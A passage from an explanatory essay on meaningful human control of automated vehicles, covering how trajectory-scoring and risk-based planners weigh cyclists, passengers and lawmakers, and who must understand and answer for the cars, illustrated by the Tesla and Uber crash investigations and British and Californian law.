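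A formula gives the car a score from 0 to 1 at every moment along a path for how well it respects a particular reason, such as keeping to its lane. F is the average score over the whole path.

The software scores the path for each group. If a group has several reasons, each reason gets a weight α, and the group's score is the sum of α × F over those reasons.

**Combine the groups.** Each group gets a weight w, and the combined score is the sum of w × the group's score.

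**Adjust for balance.** The software multiplies the combined score by a factor B, which is meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone:

B = (1 − √(Σ(w − w\*)² / n) / √(Σw\*²)) × the smallest value of w / w\*

Here n is the number of groups and w\* is each group's ideal weight, normally an equal share. B is 1 when the groups have their ideal weights and 0 when any group has no weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives about 0.40, although the paper reports 0.487.

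The balance factor protects people less than it appears to. It depends only on the weights, so once those are set, it multiplies every path's score by the same number and can't change which path scores highest. In the invented example, if the cyclist gets a weight of 0.01 and the other two groups split the rest, squeezing past scores 0.84 and the other manoeuvres about 0.60. Multiplying by B, which is roughly 0.02, reduces these scores to 0.015 and 0.011, and the car still squeezes past. The factor does reveal when a group's weight is exactly zero, because every path then scores zero. It would be more useful as a test that a manufacturer's weights must pass before the car goes on sale.

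Suryana and colleagues tried the method in a simulation of the double-line case. A cyclist rides at 5 km/h on an empty two-lane road with a 30 km/h limit. The car can follow the cyclist or pass with a small, medium or large gap. The simulated policymaker, driver and cyclist want roughly what the lawmaker, passenger and cyclist want in the commuter's case. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and following scored lowest. Giving the cyclist much more weight favoured the large-gap pass, while giving the policymaker much more weight favoured following.

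The software also has to decide when to look for a new path. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, describes a simulated car that does this when somebody's score drops below 0.7. After the car had spent 11.5 seconds behind the cyclist, the driver's score fell below that threshold, and the planner produced a path through the opposite lane. The car reached its goal in 18 seconds. The driver's impatience started the search in that run, so a threshold can favour one group before the software compares paths.

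Unlike a single score for "good driving", this approach lets an engineer see which group lost out and by how much. It can also run alongside an existing planner. But, as Suryana acknowledges, it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

### Scores that can't be compared

The small-gap pass is a surprising winner for a method designed to include the cyclist. The formulas may help explain it. Once the car has followed the cyclist for longer than the driver's patience allows, the driver's rating falls with each extra second. The policymaker's rating falls with each metre on the wrong side of the line, and the cyclist's with each metre inside a safe distance. All of them fall at the same rate:

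| What happens | Whose rating falls | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes 1 metre too close | Cyclist | 0.82 |
| The driver waits 1 second too long | Driver | 0.82 |
| The car is 3.5 metres over the line, a full lane's width | Policymaker | 0.50 |
| The driver waits 3.5 seconds too long | Driver | 0.50 |
| The driver waits 10 seconds too long | Driver | 0.14 |

Under these formulas, one metre of the cyclist's safety counts the same as one second of the driver's time. Ten seconds of extra waiting is penalised far more than driving a full lane's width over the line, so the formulas strongly favour the driver even though the weights are equal. Nobody seems to have chosen this equivalence deliberately. It follows from using the same constant, 0.2, for seconds and metres.

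Scoring everyone from 0 to 1 doesn't make the scores comparable. A passenger who arrives ten minutes late and a cyclist who ends up in a ditch could both score 0 on their own scales, although the cyclist has suffered far more. Group weights can't correct this unless whoever sets them knows what a point means on each scale.

A score can also measure the wrong thing. In Suryana and colleagues' formula, the driver's rating falls only while the car is close behind the cyclist. If the car hung back far enough, the driver's, cyclist's and policymaker's ratings would all be a perfect 1, but the commuter would still miss her meeting. The car didn't hang back that far in any of the four candidate paths, so the simulation didn't expose the problem.

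People may even disagree about whether a scale should have intermediate values. Suryana and colleagues treat obedience to the law as a matter of degree, but note that a police officer may see it as all or nothing. In the invented example, the lawmaker gives the wide overtake 0.3. If crossing the line scored 0 instead, the wide overtake's equal-weight total would drop from 0.67 to 0.57, below the 0.60 of each of the other two manoeuvres.

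One remedy is to ask people about the trade-off directly, for example how many seconds they would wait to give a cyclist another foot of room. Engineers could then set the constants from the answers. But drivers and cyclists will probably answer differently, so the engineers would still have to decide whose answers to use.

### Sharing out risk

Another remedy is to score outcomes for every group in the same unit. Physical risk is the obvious candidate, since a broken leg is bad for a passenger and a cyclist in much the same way. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, presents an influential early planner of this kind.

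For each possible path, the software estimates every road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. For example, a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.005. The harm estimate draws on American crash records and uses the speed, mass, angle and point of impact. It distinguishes people inside vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, but deliberately ignores age and sex. The software records the highest risk at any moment on the path, so a brief danger counts even if the rest of the path is safe.

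It then adds up costs for risk, comfort and speed, and the car takes the cheapest path. The risk cost has four parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Overall risk | Raises the cost when the average risk is higher |
| Equality | Raises the cost when people's risks differ more |
| Worst-off | Raises the cost when the worst possible injury is more severe, however unlikely it is |
| Responsibility | Counts the risk to people who helped create the danger for less |

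A separate limit, the maximum acceptable risk, rules out dangerous paths whenever a safer one is available. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate it with a car behind a group of cyclists. Overtaking would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them, however much time overtaking would save. If every path exceeds the limit, the software chooses one based only on risk, without weighing speed or comfort.

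The responsibility discount is the most contentious part. It is meant to deter people from stepping into the road just because they know an automated car will brake. But a child chasing a ball into the road breaks the same rule as an adult who steps out for fun. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. They keep the discount below 100%, so the software always gives some weight to everyone's safety.

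The equality part can also go wrong. Take three paths, with invented risks for the passenger and the cyclist, and give overall risk and equality the same weight. Assume that the worst possible injury is the same on every path and that nobody is to blame:

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
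| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Path B beats path A because it shifts risk from the cyclist to the passenger. Many people would think that fair, since the car creates most of the danger. But if B isn't available, the car chooses C over A, which raises the passenger's risk fivefold without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Lowering the weight on equality would avoid the problem here, but it would also weaken the reason to choose B over A.

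Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, using equal weights as an example. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car faced about as much risk with their planner as with the selfish one, but people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. The simulated crashes mostly fitted this pattern, but there were few of them, and the advantage over the selfish planner was less clear for people outside the car. The other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the researchers had to leave out responsibility.

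In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) question whether one estimate of risk can serve everybody. They point out that a car can overtake through another driver's blind spot and cut in safely by its own calculations, but still frighten that driver. They built a planner that also estimates how predictable the car looks to others, and ran it in 683 scenarios with three settings. The egoistic setting minimised the car's risk, the altruistic setting minimised everyone else's, and the collective setting averaged the two.

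Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective setting did. This is a reason to be cautious about an ethical knob that turns all the way to altruistic. However, the scenarios were ordinary junctions, merges and motorways, and the other vehicles again didn't react.

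Risk also leaves out much of what the groups care about. It doesn't account for the passenger's meeting, except through a separate term for speed, or for the lawmaker's wish that everyone follow the same rule. An engineer who adds these back has to weigh them against risk, and so faces the problem of comparing scores again.

### Good averages and badly treated people

Even with comparable scores, a path can do well overall by treating one group terribly. Go back to the version of the commuter's case in which the lawmaker counts double and the car stays behind. Now add the drivers queuing behind the car, who have a fair claim to be on the list. Give them the same weight as the passenger, and suppose they rate staying behind at 0.1 and either way of passing at 0.9:

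| | Stay behind | Overtake wide | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, lawmaker double | **0.70** | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Four groups, lawmaker double | 0.58 | 0.64 | **0.70** |

The car now squeezes past with a score of 0.70, although the cyclist rates this at 0.1. The designer only added another group that wanted to save time, and kept the cyclist's weight relative to the passenger's the same. Including more people in the reference group can therefore make things worse for someone already in it.

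Averaging within a group can hide the same kind of problem. The cyclist's rating of 0.8 for a wide overtake could mean that every cyclist finds it fairly comfortable, or that three-quarters rate it at 1.0 and the rest, perhaps children and nervous beginners, rate it at 0.2. A car that can't detect which kind of cyclist is ahead should probably not rely on the average.

Averaging over time can also hide a brief danger. Suryana and colleagues average each rating along the whole path. If a pass takes 18 seconds and the cyclist's rating is 0.1 for one second and 1.0 for the rest, the average is 0.95, even though the cyclist might die in that one second. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest risk instead, which suits safety much better, though an average may be fine for delay.

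The simplest protection is a minimum score that no total can override. If the car may never choose a path that the cyclist rates below 0.5, it can't squeeze past, whatever the weights and however many drivers are waiting. This minimum serves the same purpose in software as the legal limits that keep a two-foot passing distance off the ballot.

Not every group can have such a minimum. If all three of the original groups could reject any path they rated below 0.4, the passenger would reject staying behind, the lawmaker would reject the wide overtake and the cyclist would reject squeezing past, leaving the car with no options. It makes sense to reserve the minimum for serious physical danger, since a passenger can make up for being late.

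### Driving policies whose weights nobody wrote down

All these designs assume that an engineer can open a file and read the weights. Many newer systems learn to drive from examples, and some go straight from camera images to a path or a steering command. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach and a data set that Waymo released for testing such systems. A learned system may still consistently treat cyclists worse than passengers, but no line of code sets the trade-off between them. The trade-off depends on the examples and on how the developers judged success.

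The people who judge success can therefore become the reference group. Xu and colleagues asked expert labellers to rate three possible five-second paths in difficult situations, some involving cyclists, from 0 to 10. A system scores well if it chooses paths like those they rated highly. This has advantages over comparing a system with a single recorded drive, because several paths can be acceptable. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for heavily prioritising the car's progress and comfort. But if developers train towards the new score, their cars will learn the labellers' view of how much room to leave cyclists, and a panel of cyclists might rate the same paths differently.

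A small experiment shows how far human judgements can pull a system from a written rule. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained software to choose whether a car about to crash should stay on course or swerve. The written rule was to minimise casualties among pedestrians. During training, 70% of the reward came from a model of human preferences and 30% from fixed safety terms. The trained software followed the written rule in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, it favoured self-sacrifice over reducing casualties, a choice the human raters had tended to reward. When the researchers removed the ratings, the software followed the rule much more often.

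The experiment used only two raters, both from a college population and with no training in ethics. Mbrice and colleagues suggest that training a system on such ratings captures ethics "as humans live it", but two people are far too few to support that conclusion. The experiment is better evidence of how easily a tiny group can become the reference group. A company that hired 200 raters would have a better sample, but it would still need to check whether the sample included cyclists.

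Developers can account for the cyclist in the training objective, but the system may not learn what they intended. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car with recorded American traffic. The car earned 25 points for reaching its destination and lost 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. On these points alone, leaving the road was no better than hitting a cyclist. The researchers added a separate limit on risk, using the overall-risk, equality and worst-off parts of Geisslinger and colleagues' cost function.

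In 75 new scenarios, the average risk to other people was 0.398 without the risk limit. Under the strictest limit, it fell to 0.099 when the limit applied only to the car's own risk and to 0.071 when it applied to everyone's. In one scenario, the car came up behind a cyclist with dense traffic in the opposite lane. Without the limit, the car tried to overtake with very little room, while the version that limited everyone's risk stayed behind the cyclist.

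However, Li and Okhrin trained another version without the part of the network that tracks earlier moments. Under the same strict limit, other people faced a higher risk when this version trained on everyone's risk (0.213) than when it trained only on the car's own (0.158). The results varied a lot between scenarios, so the exact gap may not mean much. But a manufacturer can't show that its car protects cyclists just by showing that the training objective includes their risk.

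A scoring layer like Suryana and colleagues' could be added to a learned system to compare its proposed paths before the car acts. It could also infer the weights that would explain the car's choices. For example, if the commuter's car squeezed past the cyclist, and the passenger and the lawmaker counted equally, the cyclist's weight must have been less than about 71% of theirs. But this works only if the ratings are sound and the system proposes a real alternative. If every proposed path passes within two feet of the cyclist, the scoring layer can only pick the least bad one.

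## Deciding who must understand the technology

If every path a car proposes passes too close to a cyclist, someone has to notice, work out why and have the power to fix it. This is true even when the weights are well chosen, because a software update or an unfamiliar kind of road can change how a car treats cyclists. The tracing condition concerns the people who would have to notice.

### What tracing asks of a person

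Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and to accept responsibility for it. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) divide this understanding into knowledge and practical skill. For example, a supervising driver should know that her car may miss a cyclist at dusk and be able to brake in time if it does.

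Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander may be legally responsible for an autonomous weapon without feeling that its actions are his own, especially if he has had little training with it. Someone who doesn't feel responsible has less reason to look for problems. This matters because the main purpose of tracing is to have people who will prevent harm, not just people to blame afterwards.

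The person must also be able to act. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt a rule from earlier research on how people and machines share control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and they should have authority only over what they are able to control. A driver with a steering wheel and a brake pedal has full authority over her car, but if the car warns her only half a second before a collision, she is unable to avoid it.

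Users have some duty to find out in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft can swerve automatically to avoid a collision. The pilot should check the system before relying on it, but has to trust the engineers, inspectors and mechanics who worked on it. Designers therefore have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult. A carmaker that mentions a serious limitation only deep in a long manual arguably fails in this duty.

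### How much understanding is enough

Kozlovski asks whether a person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how the system typically behaves. The framework leaves this open by design, but neither answer works well for cars.

Knowing how a system typically behaves is not enough. If a car misjudges one in every 10,000 cyclists it passes, a commuter who has watched it pass 500 has about a 95% chance of never having seen a mistake, so she may reasonably think she knows how it behaves. A fleet of 100,000 such cars, each passing one cyclist a day, makes about ten mistakes a day. The manufacturer can therefore discover the problem within a week, although the commuter might not see a mistake in 20 years.

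Requiring knowledge of the system's inner workings is too strict. Even the developers of a car that learned from examples may be unable to explain exactly why it chose a particular path, so such a car would fail the requirement however safely it drove.

It seems better to ask what each person needs to know to make their decisions. A supervising driver needs to know where the car is likely to fail, how it will signal her to take over and how long she will have. An engineer who sets how much weight the car gives the cyclist needs to know when the car will start squeezing past. A regulator needs to know whether the manufacturer's tests would have revealed the problem. Explainable software would help all of them, but Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's warning that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient to close responsibility gaps.

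### The candidates

| Candidate | What they can know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | How the car usually behaves on her roads | Brake or steer, if she is paying attention and has time |
| Robotaxi passenger | Very little | Choose the destination or ask the car to stop |
| Remote operator | What the cameras show, and the company's procedures | Advise the car or permit a manoeuvre |
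| Engineer | How part of the software works and how it did in tests | Change it, if the company agrees |
| Company | Whatever its staff and fleet data reveal | Update, restrict or withdraw the cars |
| Regulator | What companies report and its own tests show | Refuse or withdraw approval |
| Public | What the cars are like to live with | Complain, campaign and vote |

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help, so the supervising driver may be a poor choice for the person who must understand the technology, even though she is there when something goes wrong. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that drivers' attention fades when their only task is to monitor, and that they often respond late or wrongly in an emergency. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov,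 2025) reports a workshop where 11 experts from research, industry and government agreed that many drivers overestimate their cars and sometimes don't know which mode the car is in. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, also reports these problems.

Better training is the usual remedy. Calvert and Zgonnikov's experts wanted regular driver assessments that keep up with software updates. But the 11 Dutch driving examiners consulted by Santoni de Sio's group opposed making monitoring a key part of driving or driver training. They thought monitoring required long practice and a temperament that not everyone has. They also complained that nobody takes responsibility for making sure buyers understand driver-assistance features. Their doubts about monitoring seem justified, because training can't keep a driver alert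 through an hour in which nothing happens, even if it teaches her where her car fails.

A remote operator can help with problems that leave time to think, such as a blocked lane beside a solid line, but can't step in when a child runs into the road. For the blocked lane, Calvert, Johnsen and George suggest in *Automated Vehicles – How to Keep Humans in Control?* that a traffic management centre could give the car permission to cross the line.

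A company can have all the necessary knowledge without any one person having it. One team may know that the car detects cyclists poorly at dusk, another that it will operate at dusk, and the manager who approves the launch may know neither. The tracing condition requires a human being who understands enough, so knowledge spread across the company doesn't satisfy it.

Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a report that left out the dragging. Calvert and Zgonnikov write that regulators used to test the vehicle as a machine and the driver's behaviour separately, but now they must also test how the vehicle behaves.

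### Scoring the candidates

Santoni de Sio and colleagues present a method for judging how well a system meets the tracing condition, which they call an evaluation cascade table. It scores four aspects, here from 0 to 5:

- **A.** Does someone or something exert operational control, such as steering and braking?
- **B.** How far is a human involved?
- **C.** How well can that person understand and use the system?
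- **D.** How well do they understand their own moral responsibility for it?

Each aspect takes the highest score of any candidate, capped at the score of the aspect before it. The last score is the result. In the published example, a car that can drive itself or let a human drive scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a result of 2 out of 5. The software received credit for operational control, without which a driverless car could not score at all.

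Here is the method with invented scores for a car with a supervising driver:

| | Driver | Engineer | Highest | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 2 | 0 | 5 (software) | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding the system | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D. Understanding responsibility | 4 | 2 | 4 | **4** |

And for a robotaxi:

| | Passenger | Remote operator | Engineer | Highest | Running score |
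|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 (software) | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C. Understanding the system | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| D. Understanding responsibility | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | **3** |

The supervised car should not score 4. The engineer understands the car and the driver feels responsible for it, and the tracing condition is supposed to rule out that split. The car gets a 4 because the table takes the best score for each aspect, even when the scores belong to different people.

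An easy repair is to take each person's lowest score on B, C and D, and give the system the highest of these. In the supervised car, the driver and the engineer both get 2. In the robotaxi, the passenger gets 0, the remote operator 2 and the engineer 3. The robotaxi now scores higher than the supervised car, 3 to 2, although nobody is driving it.

That result depends on how the company treats its engineer. If managers tell her that the remote operators are responsible for everything on the road, her score for D might fall to 1. The original method would still give the robotaxi 3, because the operator scores 3 for D, but the repaired version would give it 2.

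### The Tesla crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S. The car drove under the trailer, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the steering and speed, but neither it nor the automatic emergency brakes responded to the trailer.

Tesla knew this kind of thing could happen. It warned in the owner's manual that unforeseen circumstances could impair the system and told drivers to be ready to take immediate action. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, later found that Tesla hadn't designed Autopilot to detect crossing traffic. The car still let drivers use it on roads with crossing traffic.

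A month before his last trip, Brown had published a video in which his car, on Autopilot, avoided a collision with a truck. He knew Autopilot's typical behaviour better than most owners, and this may have encouraged him to trust it. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on during his last trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

Calvert and colleagues conclude that nobody met the tracing condition. A driver in Brown's position should have realised that he would be responsible for a crash, but probably couldn't judge the car's limits or his own ability to monitor it. The designers understood the limits but seemed not to see themselves as responsible, since companies like Tesla protected themselves with disclaimers. The claim about designers is weaker, because a disclaimer shows how a company wants to allocate blame, not what its engineers feel. An engineer could have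 felt deeply responsible but had no authority to restrict where Autopilot worked, though that would also leave a gap.

The official investigations differed in emphasis. The road-safety regulator NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, and noted that Brown should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds. In September the NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting him disengage for so long. The NTSB's approach is closer to the tracing condition, because the agency considered whether the design helped the driver do the job Tesla had given him.

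Juries have disagreed about Tesla's responsibility in other Autopilot crashes. In 2023 two California juries found in Tesla's favour. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla one-third of the responsibility for a 2019 death in Key Largo, and two-thirds to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. One verdict doesn't settle the law, but it shows that a manufacturer can be held responsible even when the driver admits to being careless.

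### The Uber crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her about six seconds before the impact, when the car was about 115 metres away and travelling at roughly 43 miles an hour. That was far more distance than it needed to stop. But the software did not determine that hard braking was needed until the last second or so. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving and had not designed the system to alert the operator, Rafaela Vasquez.

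The NTSB's 2019 final report attributes part of the delay to the software, which kept changing its classification of Herzberg and never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people who cross the road away from a crossing. The designers had effectively left such people out of the reference group, and nobody with the authority to correct this did so in time.

The NTSB named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, which she had been throughout the trip. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, and criticised Arizona's oversight. It found that Herzberg's decision to cross there contributed too.

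Prosecutors charged only one of these parties, Vasquez. In 2019 they found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The researcher Madeleine Elish says that people who take the blame for something they had little power to control are in a "moral crumple zone". Vasquez only partly fits this description. She could have looked at the road, so punishing her alone seems incomplete more than wrong.

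Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility that help explain why. People are *accountable* if it is fair to blame them, *answerable* if they can explain what happened, and an action is *attributable* to them if it reflects their own values. Vasquez was accountable for not watching. But she couldn't have explained why the software made no allowance for someone crossing there, and that omission reflected Uber's priorities rather than hers. Naming the safety driver as the responsible person therefore doesn't meet the tracing condition. Kozlovski notes that she would also need suitable training and a vehicle that let her act on her responsibility.

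### How the law allocates the roles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which also sets the standard of the careful and competent driver, divides responsibility between three roles:

| Role | Who fills it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control | Being fit to drive, and taking over when the car asks |
| Authorised self-driving entity | A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer | How the car drives itself, throughout its life |
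| Licensed operator | A company that runs journeys with no user-in-charge | Detecting and dealing with problems during a journey |

Under the Act, a car isn't driving itself if somebody has to monitor it so they can intervene immediately. A system that needs constant supervision, like the one Brown used, therefore leaves the human fully responsible as the driver. Once a car qualifies as self-driving, the user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. If the car signals her to take over, it must give her enough time and remain safe if she doesn't respond. She is much more able to meet this responsibility than a duty to watch the road for hours.

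The other two roles belong to companies, which can be fined but can't themselves understand the technology. The Act partly makes up for this by making it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. A manager nominated by the company can also be liable, which gives at least one person a strong reason to find out what the engineers know. Germany's 2021 law goes further in one respect by requiring a human technical supervisor for driverless vehicles.

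The British government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Under an earlier Act of 2018, the insurer pays victims without waiting for anyone to establish blame, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

In the United States, the answer for robotaxis still depends largely on the state. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can instead send the company a notice of noncompliance. The company must report the notice to the motor vehicle department, which can restrict the company's permit. The law makes the company answer for such a manoeuvre, but it doesn't identify a person who understood why the car made it.

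Calvert and Zgonnikov's experts warned about the difference between being liable for a crash and being able to prevent the next one. Naming someone as liable doesn't give them that ability, so the same problem may continue even if the company pays reliably.

### Whether responsibility gaps exist

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that because nobody can fully predict or control machines that learn, people must either stop building them or accept that sometimes no human will be responsible for the harm they do. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) lists the main replies. Some philosophers would tolerate these gaps in responsibility if the technology does enough good, since bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault. Others would make the software easier to explain, introduce liability without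 fault, or give machines legal personhood.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either a harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or someone is indirectly to blame, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. They think the real danger is a control gap. An autonomous machine has causal control over what it does, and people should build it so that this control is close enough to a responsible person's guidance control to keep the risk morally acceptable. If it falls short, there is a control gap, even if no one has been hurt.

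The Uber case supports those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist. The NTSB readily identified people and organisations to criticise. Uber's worst failing was putting a dangerous car on a public road, and it would have been a failing even if the car had never hit Herzberg. Companies may also find talk of responsibility gaps convenient, because it can turn a question of their legal liability into a philosophical one.

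Their argument is less convincing about forms of responsibility other than blame. Suppose a robotaxi fleet is much safer than careful human drivers, every engineer has done her job well, and one of the cars kills a cyclist. On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view there may be nobody to blame, and that seems right. But the cyclist's family can still reasonably expect somebody to explain what happened and say whether it will happen again. Santoni de Sio and colleagues list four separate responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. The others arise when people can't explain a system they are part of, when officials can't explain it to the public, and when people can't carry out their duties to prevent harm.

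The idea of a control gap also depends on the reference group, because somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable. A fleet's safety record could be acceptable for passengers but not for cyclists. Removing responsibility gaps from the theory therefore doesn't settle whose safety counts, or remove the need for people who know enough to measure safety.

### What pedestrians and engineers can ask of each other

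Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave open whether the people who understand a system must be the people whose reasons it tracks. There are good grounds for separating the two roles. If people had to understand the technology before their interests counted, a self-driving car would give least protection to children, visitors and anyone else who had never studied it. An engineer's expertise also doesn't give her authority over how much a cyclist's fear matters compared with a passenger's time. But cyclists would be poorly placed to make the technical decisions, since most of them can't tell whether a sensor will work in fog.

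Separating the roles works only if each side can get what it needs from the other. A pedestrian should be able to ask who is responsible for the cars on her street and get an explanation she can understand without an engineering degree. Telling her that the car may not detect her in heavy rain until it is 20 metres away would be more useful than describing the neural network. She should also be able to report a frightening encounter to someone with the power to change the software. And she can refuse to wear a special jacket to help the car recognise her, because making the car recognise pedestrians is the engineers' work.

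An engineer can fairly ask for a decision specific enough to build, such as "Leave at least 1.5 metres, and wait if you can't", because "Be considerate to cyclists" leaves her to choose the passing distance herself. She can also ask what she has missed, since a cyclist may know that a gap that feels ample on a calm day is frightening in a crosswind. If the public or a regulator asks for something impossible, she should be able to say so and set out the real options. If managers want to release software that she knows is unsafe, she needs the authority to stop it, or at least a protected way to warn the regulator.

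None of this will help much without records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want links in both directions between human decisions and a system's actions. People who make morally important decisions should know at the time that they are responsible for them, and investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. The researchers admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. But if a cyclist complains about a close pass, these links would let the company find out who set the passing distance, what they knew about its effects and who authorised them to choose it.

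## Checking whose values a car follows in practice

With good records, a company can find out who set a car's passing distance and why. It still has to check whether the car keeps to that distance and whether cyclists are any better off. Its cars may still crowd cyclists even if it includes them among the groups it considers, gives their safety a lot of weight and makes an engineer responsible.

### A four-step check

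1. **Name the groups and their reasons.** Ask the members of each group where possible. "Cyclists want to be safe" is too vague to test, but "a wobbling cyclist needs more room" is specific enough.
2. **Name the behaviour that should respond.** For the wobbling cyclist, this is the gap the car leaves when it passes. Decide what gap is acceptable before anyone has seen the results.
3. **Measure the response.** Change the reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. This applies the two statements that define tracking.
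4. **Report the results for each group separately.** Include the worst encounters as well as the average.

On a test track, the third step might produce these invented results. The gaps come from a road with a broken line:

| What the tester changes | What the tester measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist starts to wobble | Gap when the car passes | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| The passenger picks a faster driving style | Gap when the car passes | 1.5 m | 1.1 m |
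| A double line replaces the broken one | Share of runs in which the car overtakes | 80% | 0% |

This car responds to the lane rule but not to the cyclist's wobble, and it leaves the cyclist 40 centimetres less room when its passenger is in a hurry. The average gap alone would not show either problem.

Testers also need enough runs, because a rare mistake can stay hidden through hundreds of encounters.

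### What Tesla drivers said

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) applied a similar procedure to Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. They started from 103 existing interviews with drivers, mostly from North America. The interviewers had found the drivers largely through Tesla groups on social media, and the interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers left out four interviews in German and analysed the other 99.

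For tracking, they searched the transcripts for four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping. They then asked whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes it, and whether the driver had felt safe and trusted it. More than 80% of the comments on lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. They prevented some crashes but also missed debris on the road and reacted to obstacles that weren't there.

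Sometimes a feature worked as designed and the driver still disliked it. One driver felt unsafe when the car kept its lane but came too close to parked vehicles. Another was annoyed when the car braked hard for a vehicle turning across the road about 200 metres ahead. The researchers count this as a failure to meet the driver's expectations. The people in the turning vehicle might have welcomed the caution, so researchers who asked them could have counted the same event as a success.

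For tracing, the researchers took their criteria from Tesla's instructions, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to intervene and accept responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned using one. Twenty-six said their alertness depended on which system they were using, and 28 said the same about their readiness to intervene. They tended to relax with Autopilot on highways and to watch Full Self-Driving Beta closely, because they trusted it less. Nineteen explicitly accepted responsibility for the car. Each figure is the number of drivers who raised that point, so the other 80 did not necessarily reject responsibility.

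Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system is fully under meaningful human control. This seems sound, particularly since Tesla had chosen its Full Self-Driving Beta users partly by their safety scores, and ordinary drivers may be less careful. If anything, the test for tracing was too easy, because a driver can know that Tesla wants her hands on the wheel without knowing where the car is likely to fail.

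### Two ways to share the steering

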